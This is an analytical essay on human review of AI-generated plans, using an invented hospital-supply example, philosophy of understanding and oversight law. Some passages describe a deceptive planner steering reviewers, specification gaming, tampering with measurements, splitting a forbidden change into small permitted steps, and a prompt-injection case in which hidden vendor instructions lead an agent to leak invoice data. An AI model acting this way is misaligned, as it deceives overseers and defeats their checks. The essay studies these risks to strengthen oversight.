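# What it means for a human reviewer to understand a plan

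## Human approval of machine-made plans

Human approval of machine-made plans is a way to use AI systems in work where mistakes have serious consequences. An AI system plans how to reach a goal, and a person decides whether anyone may act on the plan. This could let people use a machine that plans better than they do while keeping the decision for themselves. Its success depends heavily on how well the reviewer can judge a plan they did not make and perhaps could not have made.

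A plan is a description of actions, in order or with conditions attached, meant to bring about a stated goal. It can be as small as a travel booking or as large as the construction of a factory. The planner is the system, here usually an AI, that searches for the plan and proposes it. The reviewer is the person who decides whether the plan may go ahead. The two rarely have the same information. A planner may have compared thousands of options against years of records, while the reviewer may have only an afternoon to study the plan but know local facts that are missing from the records.

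Reviewers could approve single actions instead of plans, but this gets harder as AI agents take on longer jobs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval of every action as impossible once the chains of action are long and complex. It recommends human decisions at defined points, which developers and operators should choose according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. One obvious point is before a finished plan is carried out, because nothing irreversible has happened yet. However, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a command, while someone who sees every command may miss the one that matters.

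Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, observes that a person who understands nothing about an AI agent's output can still approve or reject it, and that much of what passes for human oversight is "a checkpoint, not a comprehension requirement". Lumbroso isn't worried about how brief the approval is. A one-word yes can follow real deliberation if the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it.

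Under a legibility rule, people and machines may carry out only plans that a human reviewer can understand. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed a version of this rule in a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023). An AI system would ask for human approval before any consequential action, such as a large transaction or the firing of an employee. The person would have to understand the action's rationale, benefits and drawbacks, rather than just press "Okay". The system might first have to teach the person the relevant background and then quiz them on it.

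Schulman called the idea preliminary and flawed. He expected companies to want to drop the rule because it would slow them down. He thought a more serious flaw was that regulators, once involved, would come under pressure to keep AI out of work it could do well, and he compared this to a union keeping conductors on New York's subway trains. Neither objection addresses whether a reviewer who passes the quiz has understood the right thing. In Schulman's version, the system also enforces the rule on itself, so the same system proposes the plan, teaches the reviewer about it and writes the quiz.

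The word "legible" can mislead. Lumbroso uses it for a decision whose maker has recorded it in his or her own terms, so that a peer can assess it. In 1998 the political scientist James Scott used it for something nearly opposite, the way a state simplifies a society to make it easy to count from above and loses the local knowledge that made the society work. A rule that plans must be legible is meant to produce legibility in Lumbroso's sense, but it could easily produce Scott's kind instead. If reviewers approve only plans that a busy person can follow, a planner can meet the rule by simplifying the plan or by simplifying only its description.

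### The open agency model

In 2023 Eric Drexler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, worked out a fuller division of labour between planning machines and deciding people, which he called the open agency model. He presented it as an alternative to a view that had long shaped discussion of AI risk, in which a single agent has its own goals, makes its plans internally and acts on them. People may have no way to read such an agent's plans.

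Drexler splits this agent into roles. People prompt several generative models with a goal, perhaps adding a budget and a rough sketch of a solution, and the models return a range of plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans, and people choose one. Agents with narrow tasks then carry it out in small steps, on a schedule and within a budget, while further systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. Most of the proposals go unused, which Drexler regards as normal for generative models. He has in mind jobs like building a factory or developing a drug, which require many skills to be combined over time, and he notes that large human organisations work in roughly this way.

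The original article leaves the human role rather implicit. *Role Architectures*, Drexler's follow-up of the same year, states directly that "choice is a human function, supported by AI-enabled evaluation and explanation". In his 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, the advising systems also compete with one another to find problems in the plans. Dividing the labour into roles doesn't require limiting the planner's competence, and a single very capable model could fill several roles under different prompts. The person who chooses a plan may therefore be much less capable than the system that proposes it.

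In a note, Drexler writes that the components that carry out a plan must be able to interpret its description as actions, and that people may be able to interpret it too, "with caveats". He adds that plans are not Transformer activations, the streams of numbers inside the kind of neural network that underlies language models, and that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection".

Drexler is right that if one system writes a plan and another carries it out, the plan has to be in a form that the second system can use. But people may not be able to use that form. Two machines could exchange plans in a notation that no person reads, and *Role Architectures* itself mentions neural representations, designed to be explainable, as a more ambitious alternative to natural language for communication between systems. A component can also carry out a plan that specifies only the actions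 to take, so Drexler's argument doesn't show that a plan must include the reasons for those actions or their consequences.

His remark about poorly explained plans has to cover the rest, and it works differently, as a filter. Reviewers who reject badly explained plans are left with well explained ones, which are better plans only to the extent that good explanations go with good plans. In most human offices they more or less do. Whether they do for an AI planner depends on how it came to write its explanations.

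Choosing among finished plans also gives a reviewer little control. A reviewer who picks one plan out of eight contributes three bits of information, and the planner supplies everything else in the document, which may run to dozens of pages. The provision for revising plans along the way gives the reviewer more control, as long as the early steps reveal what is wrong and people can still undo those steps.

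The open agency model is not quite a legibility rule, because a reviewer might still accept a plan that is a "candidate for rejection." For safety, Drexler relies on the reviewer's understanding and also on rival planners, on critics any one of which might expose a bad proposal, and on small steps that limit the damage from any single mistake. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later synthesis of his work, he points out that human-built spacecraft reach the Moon even though no single person understands everything in a large project. But the engineers on those projects could mostly rely on one another to report a known danger, while in Drexler's scheme the critics and monitors that have to provide this assurance are themselves AI systems. Someone who wants the reviewer's approval to be a safeguard in its own right has to ask more of the reviewer than Drexler does.

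### What Article 14 requires

Lawmakers have begun to require human oversight of AI, though not with plans particularly in mind. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) names Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that already require some human involvement in AI-driven decisions. The European Union's AI Act is more specific. Its Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers must supply such a system in a form that enables the people who oversee it:

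- "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to monitor its operation;
- to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- to interpret the output correctly;
- to disregard, override or reverse the output, or not to use the system at all;
- to interrupt the system and bring it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products covered by Annex I.

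The verb "understand" occurs once in those five points, and its object is the system. Understanding the system is useful, because a reviewer who knows that a planner handles routine demand well and rare events badly will read its proposals with the right suspicion. But a person can know this before seeing any plan. The point about output comes closer to requiring that the reviewer understand the plan, since interpreting a plan correctly means knowing at least which actions it calls for. A generous reader could take the phrase to include the justification for those actions or their likely results, but the wording doesn't require a reviewer to know either.

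The duty is also only to enable understanding, so a provider can meet it with a system that its overseers could understand but do not. Article 14 requires people to check a particular output only in the case of remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions for policing and border control. *How to Test for Compliance* warns that an organisation could work through a checklist of such requirements and still fall short of the oversight the Act is meant to secure.

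### Three planners

How much a reviewer needs to understand depends on what might be wrong with the plan, which depends on the planner. Three imaginary planners will serve as test cases.

The mistaken planner aims at what the reviewer wants and honestly reports its reasons for the plan, but it has a fact wrong or is missing one.

The mis-scored planner has learned to do well on a measure its developers chose that leaves out something people care about. It may have no false beliefs, so better data would not fix the problem, and it is not trying to hide anything. Lumbroso describes a common version in which the measure is approval, and writes that an agent that learns what its supervisor accepts "has learned the supervisor, not the task".

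The deceptive planner pursues an end that the reviewer would reject, and it writes the proposal so that the reviewer will approve it anyway.

Each has a rough counterpart in the technical literature. A note to *Framework for a Hypercapable World* lists several real risks of AI, including distributional shift, where conditions differ from those in the training data; specification gaming, where a system exploits gaps in the measure its developers set; and deceptive alignment, where a system appears to share its developers' aims while holding others. Drexler sees these as problems of engineering and governance, not inevitable consequences of capability. He may be right, but a reviewer who must decide on a proposal this week cannot wait for those problems to be solved, and usually cannot tell from the proposal which kind of planner wrote it.

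### An invented example

In this invented example, the hospitals in a group of six run out of a needed drug a total of 40 times a year. They ask an AI planner how to reduce these stockouts. It proposes buying from a single supplier and cutting reserve stock from 30 days' supply to 12, and it predicts 15 stockouts a year under this plan.

The planner also considered and rejected a plan with two suppliers and the same 12-day reserve. That plan costs 4% more than the proposed one, and the planner predicts it would lead to 18 stockouts a year. Either supplier could serve all six hospitals.

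Each supplier has a 3% chance per year of a 40-day shutdown. The score the planner uses to compare plans leaves out this risk. The single-supplier plan scores better because it has a lower cost and three fewer stockouts. But if that supplier shut down, the 12-day reserve would run out four weeks before the shutdown ended.

Any of the three planners could have produced this exact proposal. The mistaken planner ignores shutdowns because the delivery records it learned from contain none. The mis-scored planner may have good information about shutdowns, but its developers rewarded it for low costs and few stockouts in ordinary years, so the information doesn't affect its choice. The deceptive planner is steering the contract to this supplier for some purpose of its own, and it leaves shutdowns out of the comparison because a reviewer who thought about them might prefer two suppliers.

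Now suppose the hospitals have a legibility rule. The proposal is short, and everything in it is familiar to anyone who has worked in a hospital pharmacy. The reviewer follows every line, answers the planner's quiz without a mistake and signs. The hospitals can fairly report that a person understood the plan before they acted on it. But "understood" could mean that the reviewer grasped what the hospitals are going to do, the case for doing it, what will probably happen as a result, or why two suppliers would have been worse.

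## Steps, rationale, consequences and rejected alternatives

Programmers who wanted machines to plan had to define a plan precisely enough for a computer to search for one. Their definitions, some of them decades old, also help distinguish the four things a reviewer might understand about the hospital plan.

### What the hospitals will do

Step-level understanding means knowing what each action in the plan is and what it directly does. A reviewer who has it can answer "How many suppliers will we buy from, and how much stock will each pharmacy hold?"

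Classical AI planning works with explicit descriptions of the world and the available actions. *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024) gives the usual definition of a plan in this field, which is a sequence of actions, π = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ), that leads from the starting state to a state in which every goal is true. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action, and effects, which are true after it. Each action can also have a cost, and the cost of the plan is the sum, C(π) = c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ).

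Suppose the hospital plan consists of three actions: sign a contract with the supplier, move all six hospitals' orders to it, and let the reserve fall from 30 days' supply to 12. A reviewer who can list these actions, with their preconditions and effects, knows everything about the plan at this level. But the list includes only the effects the planner described. *Rationale in Planning* (Polyak and Tate, 1998) found that most planning programs still relied on a convention from STRIPS, an early planning system, under which an action changes only what its description lists. If a local wholesaler closes after losing the hospitals' business, a reviewer working from such a list will not have foreseen it.

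### What each step is for

A rationale connects the steps to the goal. A reviewer who understands it can explain why it is all right to cut the reserve. The proposal's rationale might be that a supplier that gets the whole order will deliver every week, so a 12-day reserve covers a missed delivery with five days to spare.

Planning researchers write each piece of such an answer as a causal link, ⟨aₚ, f, a_c⟩. The producer aₚ is an action that brings about the condition f, which a later action, the consumer a_c, requires. In the hospital plan, the producer is moving the orders, the condition is weekly delivery, and the consumer is cutting the reserve. *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gather* (2013) treats the goal as the final step, so the links form chains that end at the goal. Anyone who can follow a chain from a step to the goal knows what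 that step is for.

A planning program can also use the links to check whether any other step would undo a condition after one action has supplied it and before another needs it. No step in the hospital plan does that. A supplier's shutdown would stop the weekly deliveries, but this check cannot find that problem because a shutdown is not a step in the plan.

In a long plan the links can be hard to see. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) gives the example of a planner for an electricity network that reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. The purpose is to meet demand in the evening, when the load is too high for anyone to reconfigure the network. An operator who didn't know this purpose could think the reversal pointless, even while knowing exactly what it does.

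People who plan together seem to want these connections. Polyak and Tate describe an experiment in which pairs of people worked out a plan over a microphone. None of the pairs conveyed the plan only as a set of actions; they also talked about goals and relevant facts, and raised problems with each other's proposals.

### The case for a plan and the reasons for choosing it

"Why one supplier?" can mean either "What justifies using one supplier?" or "What led the planner to choose one?" The offered rationale is the justification presented with the plan, and it answers the first question. The planner's reasons are the considerations that led it to choose the plan, whether or not it states them.

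Philosophers make much the same distinction about human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016, revised by Maria Alvarez and Jonathan Way in 2024) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour or justify an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. A Chancellor might introduce a sugar tax because it will reduce child obesity, which is both a reason in favour of the tax and her reason for introducing it. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The public case for the tax would be just as strong, and someone who examined only that case would find nothing wrong.

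An offered rationale is a claim about justifying reasons. The planner's own reasons are the considerations that affected its choice, such as the terms in a score. They are the counterpart of motivating reasons, but the comparison doesn't imply that a machine has desires. Like the corrupt Chancellor, a deceptive planner can present a case for the single supplier in which every sentence is true.

An offered rationale can be true, persuasive and known to the planner without being why the planner chose the plan. The encyclopedia entry describes someone who thinks there are two reasons to vacuum the house early: there will be no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. This person may act on only one of them. Reading the rationale more carefully won't show whether the planner acted on it, so a reviewer needs other evidence, such as the planner's behaviour in other cases.

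Alvarez and Way add a further category, reasons that explain an action without favouring or motivating it. Othello kills Desdemona for her supposed infidelity, but she has been faithful, so it is his belief that she was unfaithful that explains the killing. Similarly, the gap in the mistaken planner's delivery records explains its choice, though the planner never considered the gap. If it reported its own reasons completely honestly, it would mention the cost and the stockouts but not the gap.

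Older planning programs stored causal links as they built a plan, so anyone who read those links as the plan's rationale was reading a record of the program's work. A language model usually writes its plan and its justification as text, and the justification does not necessarily reflect how the model produced the plan.

### What will probably happen

A reviewer who understands the consequences of a plan can say what will probably happen if people carry it out, including side effects and failures. For the hospitals, the reviewer can say how often they will run out and what the worst is that could reasonably happen.

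A causal link by itself represents success as certain. In Polyak and Tate's example, a person reserves a table at a restaurant in order to be seated there, but someone may cancel the reservation. Probabilistic planning drops the assumption of certainty, so a reviewer who asks about consequences is asking about P(o | π, M), the probability of an outcome o given the plan π and a model M of how the world works.

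The model matters as much as the plan. The mistaken planner models suppliers as never shutting down, and so forecasts only 15 stockouts a year. The true probability of a shutdown is 3% a year, so the chance of at least one over a five-year contract is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. A shutdown would leave each of the six hospitals without the drug for 28 days, a total of 168 hospital-days. At 3% a year, that averages about five hospital-days a year.

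A reviewer who reads "15 stockouts" in the proposal learns what the planner's model predicts. That prediction is useful if the model is good, but to understand the consequences, the reviewer needs either a reasonable model of their own or grounds for relying on the planner's.

### Why not two suppliers?

Contrastive understanding is knowing why the planner chose this plan rather than a particular alternative. For example, a reviewer with this understanding can answer "What would we gain and lose by using two suppliers?" Formally, the comparison is a difference in value, Δ = V(π) − V(π′), where π is the chosen plan, π′ is the named alternative, and V measures how good a plan is.

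By the planner's score, Δ favours the single supplier on both cost and stockouts. Two suppliers have an advantage if V also covers long interruptions. A shutdown is more likely with two, because the chance that at least one of them closes in a given year is about 6%, but either can serve all six hospitals, so deliveries stop only if both are closed at the same time. If the risks are independent, the chance that both close in the same year is less than one in a thousand. Choosing the single supplier would therefore save some money and prevent three ordinary stockouts every year, but at the risk of a rare interruption that would leave all six hospitals without the drug for four weeks. A reviewer who can describe this trade-off has contrastive understanding even before deciding which option is better.

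Telling the planner about shutdowns might not change its choice. A score that only counts stockouts would treat a shutdown as six more, one for each hospital. At a probability of 3%, that would raise the yearly average from 15 to 15.18, still well below 18. The planner would then have an accurate model but still choose one supplier, because V doesn't measure how long a stockout lasts.

Δ can be calculated with the planner's V or with the hospitals'. The first value helps to explain why the planner rejected the alternative, and the second bears on whether it should have. So when a reviewer asks about alternatives, a justification can again differ from the planner's reasons.

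Contrastive understanding is also specific to the alternative in question. Someone who knows why two suppliers lost may not know why the planner didn't keep one supplier and the old 30-day reserve. Causal links don't help much here, because they show what a step is for but not why the planner passed over another step that would have worked as well. Polyak and Tate use the term "decision rationale" for a record of the issues a planner considered, the options for each, and the criteria that counted for or against those options. They found that planning researchers had given it less attention than any other part of a plan's rationale.

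### Having one without the rest

Each kind of understanding can be present when the others are missing. The operator at the transformer has the steps and may have nothing else. The following cases isolate the others:

- A patient knows that the surgeon will clear a blockage so that blood can reach the heart. This is a rationale, and the patient can have it without knowing a single step of the operation, how often it goes wrong or what the other treatments were.
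- A clerk sees an email in which a manager picks a contractor because his cousin owns the firm. The clerk knows the manager's reason. The contract itself, the official case for it and its likely results may all be a mystery.
- A commuter who has followed the same navigation app for years can say that the journey will take about 40 minutes. She may not know the next turn, the purpose of any detour or why the app avoids the motorway.
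- An official knows that one bid won because the only other bid arrived an hour after the deadline. That fully explains why the first bid won rather than the second, and tells the official nothing about what the winner will do.

An accurate record of a machine's reasoning can also leave a reader unaware of its purpose. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) describes the first generation of expert systems, programs that applied rules supplied by human specialists. These programs could display the rules that had led to a decision, but critics complained that the display lacked information about the system's general goals and strategy.

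In practice, having one kind of understanding makes the others easier to gain. A pharmacist who knows the steps and has twenty years' experience of suppliers can work out most of the consequences without being told. The commuter's forecast is more fragile because it rests on a track record, and she can't adjust it when a bridge closes. She may only expect the consequences of following the route, without understanding them.

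### Understanding and taking someone's word

The same doubt arises about all four kinds. For example, a reviewer's only reason for believing that weekly deliveries make a 12-day reserve sufficient may be that the proposal says so.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Alison Hills, who wrote *Understanding Why* (2016), thinks that understanding why something is so requires "cognitive control" over the connection between a fact and the reason for it. Her example is the belief that it is right to give money to charity because we owe help to the very needy. People can accept that sentence on someone's word with only a vague sense of how its two parts are related.

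Hills lists six abilities that come with understanding why p is true, where q is the reason. Someone who understands can follow another person's explanation and explain why p is true in their own words. They can conclude p from q, and give q as the reason when told p. They can also draw the right conclusion and give the right reason in similar cases where different facts change the answer.

Suppose p is that a 12-day reserve is enough, q is that the supplier delivers every week, and the reviewer then learns that deliveries will come every three weeks. A reviewer who understands will conclude that one missed delivery could now leave the hospitals without the drug for nine days. One who has merely accepted the sentence has no basis for that conclusion. The reviewer who understands could also ask what follows if deliveries stop for 40 days. The rationale never mentions a shutdown, but the reasoning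 that supports the reserve also shows when it would fail. A reviewer with the abilities Hills describes could therefore find the gap in the plan, but might not think to look for it.

In *Understanding and Knowing* (2015), Paulina Sliwa argues that understanding is no more than knowledge, and that people understand why something happened if and only if they know why it happened. The hardest case for her view comes from another philosopher, Duncan Pritchard. A father tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy seems to know why the house burned down, but he doesn't seem to understand why, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

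Sliwa replies that the father understands better than his son because he knows more. The father knows that frayed cables can throw sparks, that heaters can set curtains alight and that people burn houses for the insurance, so hearing about the wiring rules out many more possibilities for him than for the boy. If the boy has no idea what faulty wiring is, he knows only that a certain sentence is true, so he lacks the knowledge as well as the understanding.

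The dispute is still open. In *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, Palmira answers Sliwa by arguing that knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. But the two sides agree on much that matters for designing a review. Neither would say that a reviewer understands a plan if they can only repeat the planner's rationale.

Sliwa and Hills differ more over how a reviewer could improve. Sliwa thinks testimony can pass on understanding, to a degree that depends on what the listener already knows, so a planner could help by telling the reviewer more. Hills regards understanding as an ability, which is hard to pass on by telling. Schulman's idea that the machine should teach the reviewer and then set a quiz could suit either view, as long as the quiz asks about circumstances that differ from the plan's. Asking what the right reserve would be under a different delivery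 schedule tests whether the reviewer can use the rationale, while asking how many days' stock the plan calls for tests memory.

A reviewer's sense of having understood a plan is weak evidence that they have. According to the encyclopedia entry on understanding, the psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle when they are badly mistaken. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) similarly holds that neither confidence, nor a correct answer, nor finding an explanation clear is enough to show understanding.

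Zhu and colleagues also argue that the standard of adequate understanding depends on who has to understand what, and for what purpose. In their example, a materials scientist and someone who speaks for a community can each know enough about a new technology to do their own job without knowing the same things. But whether an explanation is true doesn't depend on who receives it, so one that satisfies its recipient can still be false.

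For the hospitals, this means the pharmacist and the finance director need not understand the same parts of the plan. Zhu and colleagues extend the idea to groups, whose members can have complementary knowledge as long as they can find it, combine it and examine their disagreements. But if the pharmacist assumes the purchasing office has looked into shutdowns, and the purchasing office assumes reserves are the pharmacist's business, each understands their own part and nobody notices the danger.

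### Two existing lists

Other researchers have already divided up what people need to know about a machine's plan. Fox and colleagues do it with questions that a user might put to a planner:

- Why did you do that?
- Why didn't you do something else, which I would have done?
- Why is your proposal more efficient, safer or cheaper than something else?
- Why can't you do that?
- Why do I need to replan at this point?
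- Why do I not need to replan at this point?

Fox and colleagues note that when a plan is short and the purpose of a step is fairly obvious, "Why did you do that?" often means "Why didn't you do something else?" To answer, they propose that the planner follow its plan up to the point where the user would have acted differently, insert the user's action and plan again from there. The planner may simply undo the user's action and return to its original plan, either immediately or after several more steps, but it can still report the difference in plan cost. It may also fail to find any plan that works, which also answers the user's question.

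This is a practical way to estimate Δ. But the reviewer has to think of the alternative, and the same model produces both the new plan and the old one. If the hospital reviewer inserts a second supplier, the mistaken planner will return a plan with a higher cost and 18 stockouts, so leaving that supplier out of the original plan will seem correct.

A question about safety might do better. To answer it, the planner would have to compare the plans by a measure it didn't use in its search, and Fox and colleagues accept that it can validly reply by pointing out this difference. A reply such as "I compared cost and the number of stockouts" would be very useful to the hospitals.

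The list has no general question about what will happen if the plan goes ahead. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that planning under uncertainty raises further questions, and the ones about replanning come closest, since they concern what the plan relied on. The list also only partly covers the planner's reasons. Fox and colleagues want to explain why a planner made its decisions, which they distinguish from making sense of the plan. But a fresh planning run justifies the chosen plan by showing that it is no worse than the user's alternative, without showing what the planner considered at the time. The difference between that justification and the planner's actual reasons is small for the programs they mainly have in mind, whose choices are repeatable and follow a known rule, but it could be large for a planner whose choices nobody can trace.

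The other list comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts the information that a display can give a human operator into three levels. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints the agent considered. Level 3 covers the agent's projection of what will happen, with the likelihood of success or failure and any uncertainty.

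The levels draw on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, then comprehends them together, and then projects what comes next. Each of Endsley's levels builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues drop that requirement and call their own levels "simply different aspects". They suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed actions and the projected outcome. Other researchers have since used Chen's levels in experiments on what operators do with each kind of information.

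No level is dedicated to rejected alternatives. The report mentions interfaces that let operators compare several solutions in a "what if" mode, but presents this as a feature of good design. Level 2 also doesn't distinguish between the reasoning an agent displays and the reasoning that produced its choice.

| What the reviewer might grasp | Questions in Fox and colleagues | Levels in Chen and colleagues |
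|---|---|---|
| Steps | Taken for granted | Level 1 |
| Offered rationale | "Why did you do that?" | Level 2 |
| Planner's reasons | The aim, though the method yields a justification | Level 2, if the display is accurate |
| Consequences | Only through the questions about replanning | Level 3, as the agent projects them |
| Rejected alternatives | "Why didn't you do something else?" and the question about efficiency, safety and cost | No level |

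Chen and colleagues treat transparency as a quality of an interface. All three levels describe what the screen shows, so a display could be perfectly transparent even if the operator understood none of it. Level 3 is also limited to the agent's own projection. Even if a display for the hospital plan showed the forecast of 15 stockouts with a margin of error, shutdowns would still be missing from it.

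Čyras and colleagues sort explanations by the questions they answer. One question, which is on neither list, is "How could I change the system to get a better outcome?" They found that existing methods of machine reasoning seldom answer it. The hospitals would naturally ask it next after learning that the score ignores how long a stockout lasts.

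## The view that understanding the steps is enough

On this view, a reviewer at the hospitals who understands a plan's steps can approve it safely without asking about anything else. The planner's reasons, forecasts and rejected options may be interesting, but safety doesn't depend on them.

### The case for checking only steps

A plan can do harm only through the actions that people or machines take under it. The corrupt Chancellor's sugar tax has the same effect on children's diets as an honest Chancellor's would. So if a reviewer has examined every action and found it acceptable, a bad motive cannot make the plan harmful.

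Steps are also the part of a plan that outsiders can check. A pharmacist, a lawyer and an auditor can each read the supply contract and compare their findings. Nobody can check a forecast of 15 stockouts until the year is over, and evidence about a planner's reasons is usually indirect. Steps come one at a time, so the reviewer can stop the plan at any of them. If one hospital moves its orders first and the deliveries arrive late, the other five still have their old suppliers.

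This standard suits a reviewer who is much less capable than the planner, because the reviewer can still recognise an action they wouldn't allow, even if they could never have found the plan or predicted its results nearly as well.

Some support for the view comes from work on training AI systems. Developers can reward a system for its results, or break a task into steps that people understand and judge how well the system does each one, which researchers call process supervision. Its supporters point out that results often arrive too late to learn from, since nobody can wait decades to find out whether an AI system correctly predicted a vaccine's long-term effects. They also argue that a system trained on results will learn any trick that makes the results look good, including tampering with the measurement. If people judge the steps and ignore the measurement, the system gains nothing from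 such tricks. People already trust some processes before seeing a result. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood the deployment plan and the parts.

A hospital planner trained in this way would probably not have the mis-scored planner's fault, because nobody would have rewarded it for a low count of stockouts. But process supervision requires more than understanding each step. Its supporters want people to know the role of each part of the work, and they imagine each proposed action coming with an argument for it. They concede that training on results usually does better on the developers' chosen measure, so a company that supervises the process will be tempted to stop. Critics add that people have limited time for supervision and might use it better by specifying the result they want.

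### Safe steps and safe totals

The argument for checking steps is valid when every step preserves the right condition. Write I(s) for the claim that the world in state s meets some safety condition, and a(s) for the state that action a produces from s. Suppose that:

- the condition holds at the start, so I(s₀) is true;
- every permitted action preserves it, so whenever I(s) is true, I(a(s)) is true as well.

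If a condition holds before a plan begins and every permitted step preserves it, then it holds after every step, however long the plan is. Programmers call such a condition an invariant. The argument doesn't depend on what the steps are for or who chose them, so even a deceptive planner could arrange the permitted steps in any order and never reach a state that violates the condition.

However, a rule can limit every step without preserving any condition that matters. Suppose one supplier provides 40% of the hospitals' drug, and a rule lets no step raise that share by more than 10 percentage points. Moving all the orders to that supplier at once would break the rule, but the planner can propose six monthly steps that each raise the share by 10 points, until it reaches 100%. Each step obeys the rule, and the reviewer can understand each one completely. In general, the rule guarantees only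 that dₙ ≤ d₀ + 10n, where dₙ is the percentage after n steps, so after six steps from 40% it permits any share.

The fourth of the six steps is the one that exposes patients to a shortage, although it is exactly as large as the third. If the supplier shuts down and the others deliver only their usual amounts, a reserve of R days' supply lasts R/d days, where d is the closed supplier's share as a fraction. A 30-day reserve therefore lasts 75 days when the share is 40% and about 43 days when it is 70%, both longer than a 40-day shutdown. The fourth step raises the share to 80%, and the reserve then lasts only 37.5 days.

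Putting the limit on the total works for one quantity, but separate limits on two quantities can still allow an unsafe combination. If no supplier may have more than 60% of the orders, the reviewer will refuse the third step, and the hospitals have an invariant. But the plan also cuts the reserve, so suppose the hospitals also require at least 16 days' supply. Each limit is safe if the other quantity stays where it started, because 30 days' supply lasts 50 days at a 60% share, and 16 days' supply lasts 40 days at a 40% share. A planner that goes to both limits leaves a reserve that lasts only 27 days. The hospitals need the condition R ≥ 40d, which limits the share and the reserve together.

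Shutdowns are only one danger. The hospitals might also want limits on how much money they commit to long contracts, how many local wholesalers lose their business, and how few of their staff still know how to order from anyone else. Engineers can come close to listing every such total in advance for a lift or a railway signal, because it has few possible states and a long record of failures. Nobody could do so for a plan that affects suppliers, staff and patients, because its possible effects have no clear limit. Whoever writes the list has to foresee what could go wrong, which takes more than knowing the steps.

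Software developers already use incomplete lists of this kind as tests that a program must pass after every change. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, made 500 program changes that altered some documented behaviour but still passed the existing tests. In one of their examples, a program that used to score answers by exact match now scores them by similarity of meaning, so its scores no longer measure the same thing. Sun and colleagues selected changes with this property, so their collection proves that such changes exist but doesn't measure how common they are.

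A machine may be able to track the condition if the person who sets the task can state it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an AI agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user allows the tool, has approved the recipient and has no reason to doubt the file's name, so the action is forbidden only because of the file's history.

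Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which sources went into each file and copies that record to anything made from the file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, it cut one agent's rate of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%. The monitor could do this because the user had said at the start what must not leave, whereas the hospitals never mentioned shutdowns.

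### Proofs that nobody has grasped

Mathematics offers the best example of steps being enough. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the length of a written version at 60,000 pages. According to McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, no human has read the code through. Even so, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within a day, after several independent checking programs had accepted it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

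Mathematicians distinguish between checking a proof line by line and grasping it as a whole. Checking shows that each line follows from earlier ones. Someone who grasps the proof can also summarise its main idea, explain how the parts fit together and use the idea on another problem. Computers have done the checking for the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody yet grasps the proof. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

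The theorem is true even if nobody has insight into its proof, because Lean's rules lead from true statements only to true statements. Claude's reasons for choosing each step don't affect this. De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight. They have a point about what mathematicians want from proofs, but someone who only needs to rely on the theorem can already do so.

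Unlike a proof, a plan can have the wrong goal. The nearest equivalent in mathematics is proving the wrong statement, which does happen. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any proof of it. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and Xena reports that in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

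Experts had carefully vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. The hospitals have no comparable checks for their goal. "Few stockouts at low cost" omits how long a stockout lasts, even though it looks right.

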